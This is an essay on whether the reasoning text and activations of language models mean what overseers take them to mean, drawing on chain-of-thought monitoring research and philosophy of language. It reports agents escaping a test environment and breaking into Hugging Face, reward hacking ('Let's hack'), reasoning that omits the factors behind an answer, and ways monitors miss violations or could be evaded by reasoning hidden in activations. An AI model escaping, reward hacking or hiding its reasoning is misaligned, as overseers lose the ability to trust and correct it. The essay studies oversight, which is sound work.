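# Whether the meaning of a language model's reasoning text and internal activations is fixed for the people who oversee it

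## What overseers read, and four senses in which its meaning could be fixed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. Overseers, the people and monitoring models that judge a model's conduct, can read this text to learn what the model is doing and why. They can also inspect its activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each piece of text. Overseers rely on both, which makes sense only if the reasoning text and activations mean what overseers take them to mean.

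OpenAI already monitors activations and reasoning text together, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). Probes, which are small classifiers, first look for chosen patterns in the activations. Other models then examine the reasoning text and the record of tool use, and the system alerts human staff when it finds a problem. OpenAI tested the system on the logs of a July 2026 incident in which its own agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

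### How a model produces the two signals

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. It begins by turning every token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and these vectors go through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes an update from the vector there and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector at that position. The residual stream is the running sum at a position, and an activation is the vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one token is drawn at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

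The new token joins the text and the process starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the sequence of tokens after k cycles, S(0) is the user's input, M is a forward pass together with its draw, and ⊕ means "append". If S(k) ends in "check the" and the draw yields "total", then S(k+1) ends in "check the total", and that longer sequence is the whole input to the next cycle.

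Models store intermediate vectors from earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. But an engineer could delete the cache and get the same vectors back by running the text through the network again, so the sampled token is the only new information that one cycle passes to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits, while a single activation contains thousands of numbers. Levy and colleagues infer that the tokens serve as the stored state of a computation, regardless of how an English reader interprets them.

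In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and onward to later positions, but it cannot go from a late layer back to an early one within the network. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that it can return to the early layers only through the sampled text. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text, though models that loop internally can take more steps without writing.

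Overseers see different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the internal computation, the raw reasoning tokens, a summary that the provider releases in their place, and an explanation written for users. A summary may omit the hesitation and backtracking in the raw text, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Questions about what a model means by its words concern the raw tokens, so an outsider who has only a summary also has to ask how accurately the summariser represented them.

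### What each stage of training does to the wording

In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Because every token is a target, this directly shapes how the model predicts wording, but the wording is other people's, since the model has no chain of thought of its own at this stage. Pretraining produces a strong tendency to continue text as people would, which Korbak and colleagues call a natural-language prior.

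Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a smaller set of examples that the developer chose, such as questions with good answers. If the examples include worked reasoning, this stage directly trains how the model words its own reasoning, because it raises the probability of each token in the example. If they contain only answers, it affects the reasoning only indirectly, if at all.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. Attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward, and the optimiser makes their tokens more probable, including the reasoning tokens. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is in good English or gives a true account of how the model reached its answer. Training can still change the wording, since phrasings that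 happen to accompany success become more frequent. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought at this stage to activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) draws the hopeful conclusion that a model should have little reason to keep misconduct out of its reasoning if training never punishes what it writes there.

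Actual training runs can put pressure on the reasoning. Developers may limit its length, and a reward for pleasant final answers can also affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Some researchers use process supervision, which scores the reasoning steps themselves. OpenAI has also applied pressure by accident, disclosing that in some reinforcement learning for recent models, the automated graders that informed the reward had scored the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A few months earlier, the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had advised against deliberate pressure of this sort, recommending that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

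### The case for reading the chain of thought

Korbak and colleagues set out the argument for monitoring in a position paper of July 2025. They come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organisations. They give two reasons to expect informative text. On hard tasks, a model needs to write its reasoning down because it can take only so many dependent steps in one forward pass. Models also often write their reasoning down when the task is easier, and researchers have found them writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Korbak and colleagues put less weight on this tendency because a future model that knew of the monitoring might override it.

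"Chain of Thought Monitorability" uses the argument about hard tasks to derive what it calls the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The architecture supports the claim about memory but not the claim about understanding. The paper concedes that a model could in principle use its tokens with completely different meanings that nobody could decode, but holds that current models don't because of the natural-language prior. So the case for monitoring depends partly on a claim about meaning that the architecture cannot settle.

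Monitoring would still have other limits even if the words meant exactly what they appear to mean. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a model could write something harmless while carrying out the incriminating steps in its activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one layer of protection among several. They also ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

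Evidence since then has become less favourable. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability, but warned that larger runs might. By November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they scale. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that base models which predict text better can do more without any chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. But OpenAI also reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability itself for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought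 Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

Laboratories still rely on these signals in their safety arguments. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of such cases. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evidence that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and for reasoning that stays monitorable, if necessary by using a second model to translate it into readable text. A translation can be right or wrong only if the original has some content, so the question of meaning arises here too.

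### Four senses of "fixed"

Suppose a model working through an expense claim writes "check the total". An overseer takes this to mean that the model is about to add up the figures again. Someone who says the meaning of the phrase is fixed could be making any of four claims.

The content may be *determinate*, meaning that there is a fact about what the phrase is about. If every claim in the model's training fitted on one page, the page total and the claim total would always have been the same number. Perhaps nothing in the model's training, usage or internal workings would then settle which of the two "total" refers to. It would still be settled that some sum needs checking, and the model and the overseer can agree on that. Later training can leave that agreement intact, and experiments can confirm it, but more evidence would not supply the missing fact about which total is meant.

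The content may be *shared*, meaning that it matches the overseer's interpretation. Reinforcement learning might have turned "check the total" into a marker for "go on to the next item", and the model might always use it that way. The phrase would then have a definite content, which could survive further training. An overseer could discover that content by deleting the phrase from many transcripts and watching how the model continued, but would misinterpret the phrase by reading it as ordinary English.

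Content is *stable* if it stays the same through further training. An overseer might interpret a phrase correctly today and have good experiments to support this. After another month of reinforcement learning, the same words might accompany a different operation, and the interpretation would be out of date.

Finally, the content may be *recoverable*, meaning that the overseer's evidence is enough to identify it. Suppose the phrase means "add up the figures again", the overseer reads it that way, and later training preserves that meaning. If the overseer has only transcripts of claims whose totals were already correct, those transcripts may look the same whether the model repeated the addition or moved straight on, in which case the overseer cannot show that this reading is correct.

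Activations raise the same questions, except that a vector has no everyday reading, so a researcher has to supply an interpretation. For example, a researcher might find a direction in the activations that correlates with wrong totals and label it "arithmetic error". Whether the content is shared then depends on whether the label matches how the network uses the direction. The network might instead use it for anything unexpected in a column of figures.

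The senses also call for different remedies. An overseer can run more experiments if the evidence for a meaning is thin, and repeat them after each round of training if the meaning is unstable, but neither remedy helps if there is no fact about what the text or activations mean.

### Legibility, shared meaning, faithfulness and monitorability

Most evaluations of reasoning text don't measure its meaning. Some measure *legibility*, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not they interpret it correctly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary language model score legibility. Text can be hard to follow without having a private meaning. For example, most readers wouldn't understand a model that wrote "chk ttl, c/f p2", but a bookkeeper would recognize a note to check the total carried forward to page two.

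*Shared meaning* can fail in text that anyone can follow. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program adds 10 to each result before writing it down, so it records 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it subtracts 10 when it reads a result back. The program works correctly and the numerals are clear, but a reader who takes them at face value will misunderstand every one.

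*Faithfulness* means that the text reports the factors that produced the answer. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and this encoding contributes causally to the output. A model can use words as its readers do and still omit a factor that produced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment of April 2025 in which researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

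*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour from the signals available. OpenAI stresses that it depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored. The company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores it by multiplying two rates: the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misconduct and clears 90 per cent of the rest scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Evaluators measure faithfulness differently. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question and guesses its answer to an altered version. The faithfulness score is how much better the predictor guesses with the reasoning than without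 it.

A monitor can misjudge readable text even when it has the reference answer. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury graded 42 per cent of the analyses correctly, while always giving the most common grade would have been right for 53 per cent. All three models accepted one analysis that blamed an overflow on hidden null characters. Two human experts rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. Removing an activation direction related to the stated reasoning changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This difference, at the edge of statistical significance, is some evidence that the stated reasoning had a causal link to the verdicts.

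Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only records of actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

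A monitor's success is no easier to interpret. In a different experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning text helped.

Reasoning text must have a meaning to be faithful, but not to be monitorable. "Check the total" can be a false report only if it means something that could be false. If a meaningless string regularly appeared before a model falsified a figure, however, a monitor could learn to flag that string. A high monitoring score therefore doesn't show that anyone understood the text.

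## What could give a signal its meaning: convention, function and interpretation

English speakers use the word "total" for sums because other speakers do, and a different word would have worked as well. This use is a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts agree that conventions are "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the rest of the world determines them. The philosopher David Lewis gave a famous analysis of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. In his model of signalling, a signal has a definite meaning that an observer can't work out from the signals alone.

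### Lewis's signalling game

The model has a sender, who can see the state of the world, and a receiver, who can't see it but has to act. Suppose one clerk checks expense claims, half of which have the right total. For each claim she passes a red or a blue card to a second clerk, who can't see the figures and must approve the claim or return it. Both clerks earn 1 if the second clerk approves a correct claim or returns a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

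Two arrangements work perfectly. In system A, a red card goes with a wrong total and a blue card with a right one, and the second clerk returns the claims that come with red cards. In system B the colours are reversed. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the same two-state game and traces the existence of two solutions, called signalling systems, to the fact that the signals are arbitrary at the start. The clerks' average earnings depend on whether their rules match:

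| | Second clerk follows A | Second clerk follows B | Second clerk ignores the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk follows A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First clerk follows B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each signalling system is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own rule (*Content in Simple Signalling Systems*). If both clerks follow A and one switches to B, their earnings fall from 1 to 0.

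Suppose an auditor sees only the cards and assumes system A when the clerks are using B. The auditor will misread every card, which is worse than guessing, and can't detect the mistake from the cards because both systems produce about half red and half blue cards in random order. The cards also carry the same amount of information in both systems. The information that a signal carries about a state is log₂[P(state | signal) / P(state)], so a red card carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit in favour of a wrong total in system A and 1 bit in favour of a right total in system B.

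The auditor could discover the code by looking at a few of the claims, or at what the second clerk did with them. Uneven frequencies would also help, since an auditor who knew that nine claims in ten were correct could infer that the more common card meant a right total. So the cards have a determinate meaning, which the auditor doesn't share but could recover with the right evidence.

Even the complete records leave open whether a red card in system A means "this total is wrong" or "return this claim". Only a wrong total calls for a return, so the clerks would behave the same way on either interpretation.

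### How a code can arise without agreement

Lewis assumed that both players choose their rules rationally and have common knowledge of the situation, meaning that each knows the set-up, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Brian Skyrms replaced these assumptions with natural selection or simple learning. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) mentions signalling among bacteria, bees and birds, none of which agreed on a code beforehand.

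Urns provide a simple model of how the clerks learn. The first clerk has one urn for right totals and one for wrong totals, each containing a red ball and a blue ball. The second clerk has an urn for each colour of card, containing an "approve" ball and a "return" ball. Each clerk draws at random from the relevant urn, does what the ball indicates and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind. Suppose the first total is wrong, the first clerk draws red and the second draws "return". The chance that the first clerk shows a red card for the next wrong total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that a red card leads to a return. Averaged over right and wrong totals, the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 37/72, or about 51 per cent. This small advantage makes similar successes more likely, so it tends to grow.

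*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proves that the expected payoff in games of this kind increases on average and converges. It cites an earlier proof that with two states, two signals and two acts, the players end up with a perfect signalling system. Early luck determines which of the two possible systems they reach.

Larger games can settle on flawed codes. With three states and three signals, one signal may come to stand for two states while the other two signals both stand for the third. The receiver then has to guess between the two states that share a signal, and the payoff levels off at 2/3. Hu and colleagues proved that such flawed outcomes have a positive probability. Barrett writes in an abstract on PhilArchive that merged signals are more likely when some states are more common than others.

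An observer can also see more language-like structure in a code than it has. Freeborn describes a game with four states (a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit) in which one sender signals the type of garment and another signals the colour. An observer would assume that each signal has its own meaning. But the usual receiver learns a response to each pair of signals and nothing about either signal separately, so if the colour signal is missing, it can't use the garment signal either. Freeborn had to design different receivers, which learn from the separate parts, to get behaviour that fits the observer's interpretation. Similarly, someone reading a model's reasoning could be right about what a whole phrase does but wrong to think that each word contributes its usual meaning.

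### The overseer as bystander

Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward resembles this game, but only by analogy, and no theorem about urns shows that a particular language model has a private code. The forward passes that write a reasoning token are the sender, the later passes that read it are the receiver, and the reward depends on the final answer. Suppose a model wrote "the total is right" whenever the total was wrong, then treated those words as a cue to add up the figures again. It would answer as well, and earn the same reward, as if it had used the words normally. The overseer is in the auditor's position because the reward doesn't depend on whether the overseer understands the text. The overseer could misread the text without anyone intending to hide its meaning, unlike in steganography, where a sender deliberately hides a message in innocent-looking text.

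The analogy is weakest at the starting point, because the urns begin with equal numbers of balls, whereas a model begins reinforcement learning with strong habits from human text. It is as if every urn started with a thousand extra balls favouring system A. Because A is an equilibrium, changing only the sender's habits or only the receiver's would lower the reward, so learning would normally strengthen the human convention. A word's meaning can shift more easily when the task doesn't use its ordinary meaning, since the model then loses no reward by using the word differently.

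The sender and receiver inside a model also share one set of weights. A single update can therefore change both how the model writes a phrase and how it responds to that phrase, whereas two clerks would have to change their habits separately. This might make the human convention easier to preserve or easier to abandon, and we can't tell which from the game. Later passes also see the original question and all the earlier text, while the receiving clerk sees only a card. They might therefore work out again whether the total is right, without using what the model wrote about it.

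Overseers also see more than the auditor. They usually have the question and the answer, and they may be able to edit the reasoning and see what changes. If a model reversed "right" and "wrong" when checking expense claims, they could detect the reversal by adding up the figures themselves. The auditor's problem is more serious for intermediate steps that nobody can check independently, such as a remark that one approach to a proof looks more promising than another.

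### Information as a source of content

The clerks' use of the cards explains what the cards mean. To explain what activations mean, philosophers have mostly drawn on theories they developed for brain states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle, the internal item that carries content, from the content itself, and points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. A theory of content should explain why a vehicle represents cats, for example, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Suppose the vehicle is a direction in a model's activations that is usually active when an expense claim has a wrong total.

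On informational theories, the direction's content depends on what it carries information about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which the direction's activity carries the information that a total is wrong just when, given that activity and suitable background conditions, the probability that the total is wrong is 1. Other philosophers require only that the activity raise that probability. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H measures uncertainty. A state R carries information about a feature z whenever this quantity is above zero, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

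Activations meet this condition easily. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes given only the model's activations classified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

But information is too common to fix a signal's meaning by itself. Mutual information is symmetrical, so if an activation carries information about a wrong total, the total also carries information about the activation, and nobody would say that the total represents the activation. Jerry Fodor identified a deeper difficulty, called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse can also cause in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents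 "dog, or horse in poor light", and the horse case isn't a mistake. Similarly, if smudged receipts sometimes activate the direction for wrong totals, a purely informational theory gives no reason to call those cases errors. Fodor's answer was that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones. A painted mule can trigger the concept of a zebra only because zebras trigger it, but zebras would trigger it even if painted mules didn't.

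### Function, and who uses the signal

Teleosemantic theories explain how a state can misrepresent by tying its content to its function. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's function is to do what explains why selection preserved states of that kind, and a particular state can fail to do it. Karen Neander's version focuses on what causes the state. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads with these states caught more flies. On her view, the states represent small, dark, moving things because their function is to respond to them.

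Nicholas Shea looks instead at why the resulting behaviour lasted. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses Shea's account to explain when a frog succeeds. Frogs kept snapping at little black flying things because these tended to be flies, or to be nutritious. A frog that catches a black pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and moving.

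The same choice arises for models that learn from reward. Suppose a direction is active when an answer is correct, and the automatic checker accepted all the correct answers in training and no others. On a theory like Neander's, the direction's content depends on which features of the answer it has the function of responding to, and could be "this answer is correct". On a theory like Shea's, the content depends on what explains the model's success in training. That might be the checker's approval, in which case the content could be "the checker will accept this answer". No example from training would show which content was right.

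Shea's account also emphasises the parts of a system that use a state, which Landau and Keren call its downstream consumers. In a transformer, these are later layers and later token positions. A probe can show that an activation contains information about wrong totals, but content in Shea's sense depends on what the network does with that information. Othello-GPT passes one test of this kind of use. When researchers altered the activations that their probes had identified, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

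Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the information is in a form the system can exploit, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Harding has turned similar conditions into tests for probes. Yetman asks for robust rather than successful behaviour because he thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. A model that failed a test on purpose might be a similar case, since it could use an accurate representation of the right answers to avoid them.

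### Whether training can stand in for evolution

Theories based on selection apply to language models only if training can play the role of evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can, because training retains weights that reduce error much as natural selection retains traits that improve fitness. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while an optimiser moves the weights towards lower error, since both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Shea's account doesn't depend on this comparison, because it already includes learning from feedback among the processes that can give a state its function.

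Williams adds that different kinds of training set different standards of success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, most people might go on writing "Warsaw" for a while. A model that has only been pretrained would still succeed by naming Warsaw as the capital, because its task is to predict what people write. If human raters had also trained the model to give true and helpful answers, the same response would be a failure. The same reasoning can be applied to RLVR, which sets a standard only for the final answer. The reasoning tokens would then have whatever function helped the model reach accepted answers, and that function could differ from the one those words have among people.

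Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a well-known objection to any theory that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy would behave exactly as the person does, but on Millikan's theory its states would have no content. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts this for a newly created Swampman but thinks that its states acquire content once it begins to interact with the world and learn from feedback. If history does matter, two models with identical weights could in principle differ in what their activations represent. An overseer couldn't then determine the content from the weights and activations alone, and would also need to know what training had rewarded.

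### Structural correspondence

Other philosophers start from the resemblance between a map and a city. A structural correspondence is a mapping f from internal states to external things that preserves relations. If states a and b stand in relation R, then f(a) and f(b) stand in a corresponding relation S. Williams reviews several examples in language models. The activations for "violet", "turquoise" and other colour words resemble one another roughly as the colours do. Positions along certain activation directions match the order of historical events.

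Correspondences are easy to find. Williams points out that distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. He therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which means that later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the outside world.

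An experiment by Merullo and colleagues gives some evidence for the first requirement, that later processing uses the relation. They found that a model's answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when certain layers added a particular vector, and that the same vector could change "China" to "Beijing". Their intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only moved the right capital higher in the model's ranking of possible answers.

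The second requirement is harder to test, because the vector might correspond either to the relation between countries and their capitals or to a pattern in which words people write together. These usually agree, but they probably differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations to fit first one and then the other, and comparing the effects on its performance. Chen and colleagues have done part of this by pushing activations away from those that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, which made the model worse at naming the city's country. They didn't run the corresponding test for word patterns, so their result doesn't rule out the word-pattern explanation.

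Some philosophers doubt that theories of content describe a fact about internal states. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) cites Frances Egan's view that attributions of content are posits that theorists use to make sense of a system. A researcher who holds this view could prefer the label "wrong total" because it explains more than the alternatives, without claiming that the direction has this content independently of anyone's interpretation.

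### Quine on translation

W. V. Quine argued that the facts leave meaning open even in human language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The only evidence for a translation is how speakers behave in observable circumstances.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Observing when speakers assent to "gavagai" can't separate these meanings.
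3. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but needs a translation of "same" to do so. A translator who prefers "rabbit part" can render the word as "part of the same rabbit as", and the speakers' answers will still fit.
4. Incompatible translations of the language therefore fit all the possible evidence.
5. There are no facts about meaning beyond those that such evidence could settle.

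Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than that the correct translation can't be recovered from the evidence. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence also leaves room for rival theories in physics, and that nobody takes this to show that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that the choice of translation would remain open even given all the physical facts. On his view, access to a model's activations would give overseers more physical facts but wouldn't guarantee a unique interpretation.

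Lewis intended his signalling model as a response to Quine's scepticism about meaning, according to *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. In the model, the link between a red card and a wrong total is a fact about the clerks' behaviour and interests. In one reply, recorded in Rescorla's *Notes to Convention* (2024), Quine objected that Lewis's account of analyticity, or truth by virtue of meaning, relied on possible worlds, a notion that needed explaining as much as meaning itself. Lewis's model also leaves part of Quine's problem unsolved, because it doesn't settle whether the red card describes the total or gives an instruction.

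### Putnam on permuted reference

Hilary Putnam's argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is about which objects words refer to. It needs no unknown language:

1. An interpretation pairs each name with an object and each predicate with a set of objects. "Claim A is wrong" is true if the object for "claim A" belongs to the set for "wrong".
2. Take any permutation π, a rule that exchanges objects one for one, and apply it to the whole interpretation. "Claim A" now refers to π(A), and "wrong" now applies to π(x) whenever it used to apply to x.
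3. A belongs to the old set exactly when π(A) belongs to the new one, so the sentence keeps its truth value. The same holds for every other sentence if π also permutes the relations.
4. So even a complete list of the true sentences can't single out one interpretation.
5. Nothing else singles one out either.

Suppose there are only two expense claims, A with a wrong total and B with a right one, and that π swaps them. "Claim A" then refers to B, and "wrong" applies only to B. "Claim A is wrong" is still true, and "claim B is wrong" is still false. Putnam's full version preserves the truth value of each sentence in every possible world. The auditor who assumed the wrong card system got every claim wrong, but someone using a permuted interpretation would agree with everyone else about which sentences were true.

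Most people who reply to the argument deny its fifth step. On a causal theory, "claim A" refers to a particular document because people's use of the name traces back to that document rather than the other. Putnam answered that this only adds more theory, since a permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Lewis and others responded that reference depends on the causal relation itself, not on anyone's theory of it. For a model trained on text, the causal route is indirect. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that cats cause text about cats, which causes activations. Williams sees a significant hurdle for this kind of proposal, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional.

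Lewis's own solution, in papers of 1983 and 1984, was that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them are genuinely alike. He held that, among the interpretations that fit people's use of words, the correct one assigns words more natural properties. Being a rabbit, for example, is more natural than being whatever a permutation puts in a rabbit's place. This solution requires an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers reject. Neural networks add another difficulty, because a property that is simple for a network to compute might look arbitrary to a person. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition into parts, and recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

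How a state is used can narrow the choice of interpretation further. Someone who counts rabbits will reach a smaller number than someone who counts rabbit parts. Quine could adjust the translation of the number words to compensate, but a researcher who can follow how a network counts has less freedom, because an interpretation must also fit what each component does with its inputs. This favours theories that give weight to a state's consumers, the components that use it. Structure alone does less to meet Putnam's challenge because, as Goldstein and Levinstein concede, several sets of properties could share the same structure, which would leave open which of them a state refers to.

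### Prediction without unique reference

An overseer who wants to know whether a model will falsify a figure needs to predict the model's behavior. Two interpretations of an activation, such as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", may lead to the same predictions in every situation, including when a researcher alters the activation. If so, the overseer doesn't need to choose between them for this task.

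Other ambiguities do matter, such as the one between "this answer is correct" and "the checker will accept this answer", which lead to different predictions when the checker has a flaw. An overseer can build a checker with a known flaw and test whether the direction is active for wrong answers that the checker accepts. Quine's and Putnam's arguments don't make this experiment harder. Even if training had left the direction's meaning indeterminate, the weights and the input would still determine the probability of each output, so the overseer could still learn how the model behaves.

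Judgments about honesty depend more directly on content. Williams and colleagues explain that lying, as philosophers usually define it, involves making a false statement that the speaker doesn't believe. To detect a lie from activations, an overseer would have to compare what the model's text says with what the model believes, if it has beliefs at all. Permuting the meanings of both in the same way would preserve any contradiction between them. But in practice, the overseer reads the text as English and interprets the activations using labels researchers chose. If a direction labelled "wrong total" actually responds to anything unusual in a column of figures, it could be active when the model truthfully writes that the total is right. The overseer would then wrongly conclude that the model was lying.

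## The argument that training on human text fixes the meaning of the reasoning

The clerks in Lewis's game could have settled on either card system, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from human writing. The strongest argument that its reasoning text means what it appears to mean relies on those habits. Its core appears in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), which argues that a model trained to predict human text should come to use tokens with the meanings people give them, because those meanings help it predict what people write next.

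Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The taxi cost 40 and lunch cost 25, so the total is 65." The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that uses "total" as people do might give "65" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. A model that used "total" for the difference would favour "15", and if it gave "65" a probability of only 0.01, its penalty would be 6.6 bits. Over an enormous number of documents, the optimiser tends to remove patterns of prediction that produce such large penalties.

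A conclusion about the reasoning of a finished model needs further premises:

1. Pretraining gives the model human usage.
2. When the model writes its reasoning, the sampled tokens return to it as ordinary text, and it responds to them according to the same usage.
3. Later training is too weak to replace this usage, or isn't directed at replacing it.
4. Long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the tokens.

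Premises 1 and 2 would make the meaning shared at the end of pretraining, and premise 3 would keep it stable. Premise 4 ensures that the text contains some of the work an overseer wants to know about. None of them makes the content more determinate than human usage is. If Quine was right that usage doesn't settle what "rabbit" refers to, a model that learns English from people inherits the same indeterminacy.

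### Predicting words and using them

People usually write "I have checked the total again" after checking it. A model can learn where this sentence tends to occur in their documents without learning to write it only when its own network has repeated the addition. Predicting how people use words is therefore different from using them to report one's own computation. Levy and colleagues add that the tokens store the state needed for the next cycle. They aren't a log of earlier work, since many different computations could have led to the same state.

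Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid much of this objection by claiming only that people can understand the intermediate values in a model's computation, not the algorithm that produces them. Their example is a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. If "The answer is 8" becomes "The answer is 7" in the next draft, we can tell that the model's best guess has changed, but not why. Similarly, "the total is 65" can have its usual meaning even if the model reached the number by an unusual method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that ordinary language models also imitate how people write out their reasoning, so the text often does show the steps.

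This argument works better for statements about the problem than for statements about the model itself. Pretraining does connect some self-descriptions to what follows them. In human text, a second addition often follows "let me check the total", so a model that predicts human text well will tend to write one there. But if a model writes "I have checked the total" and no check appears in the text, pretraining gives an overseer little reason to believe it.

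Human text also reflects more than the meanings that people attach to words. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede, their argument would be a guarantee only if those meanings alone had produced the training text. Reports of experiments also depend on physical laws, and a model could find regularities in them that nobody has noticed. It might then use a remark about the colour of a crystal to stand for a property that chemists don't know about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such effects to be unimportant in practice.

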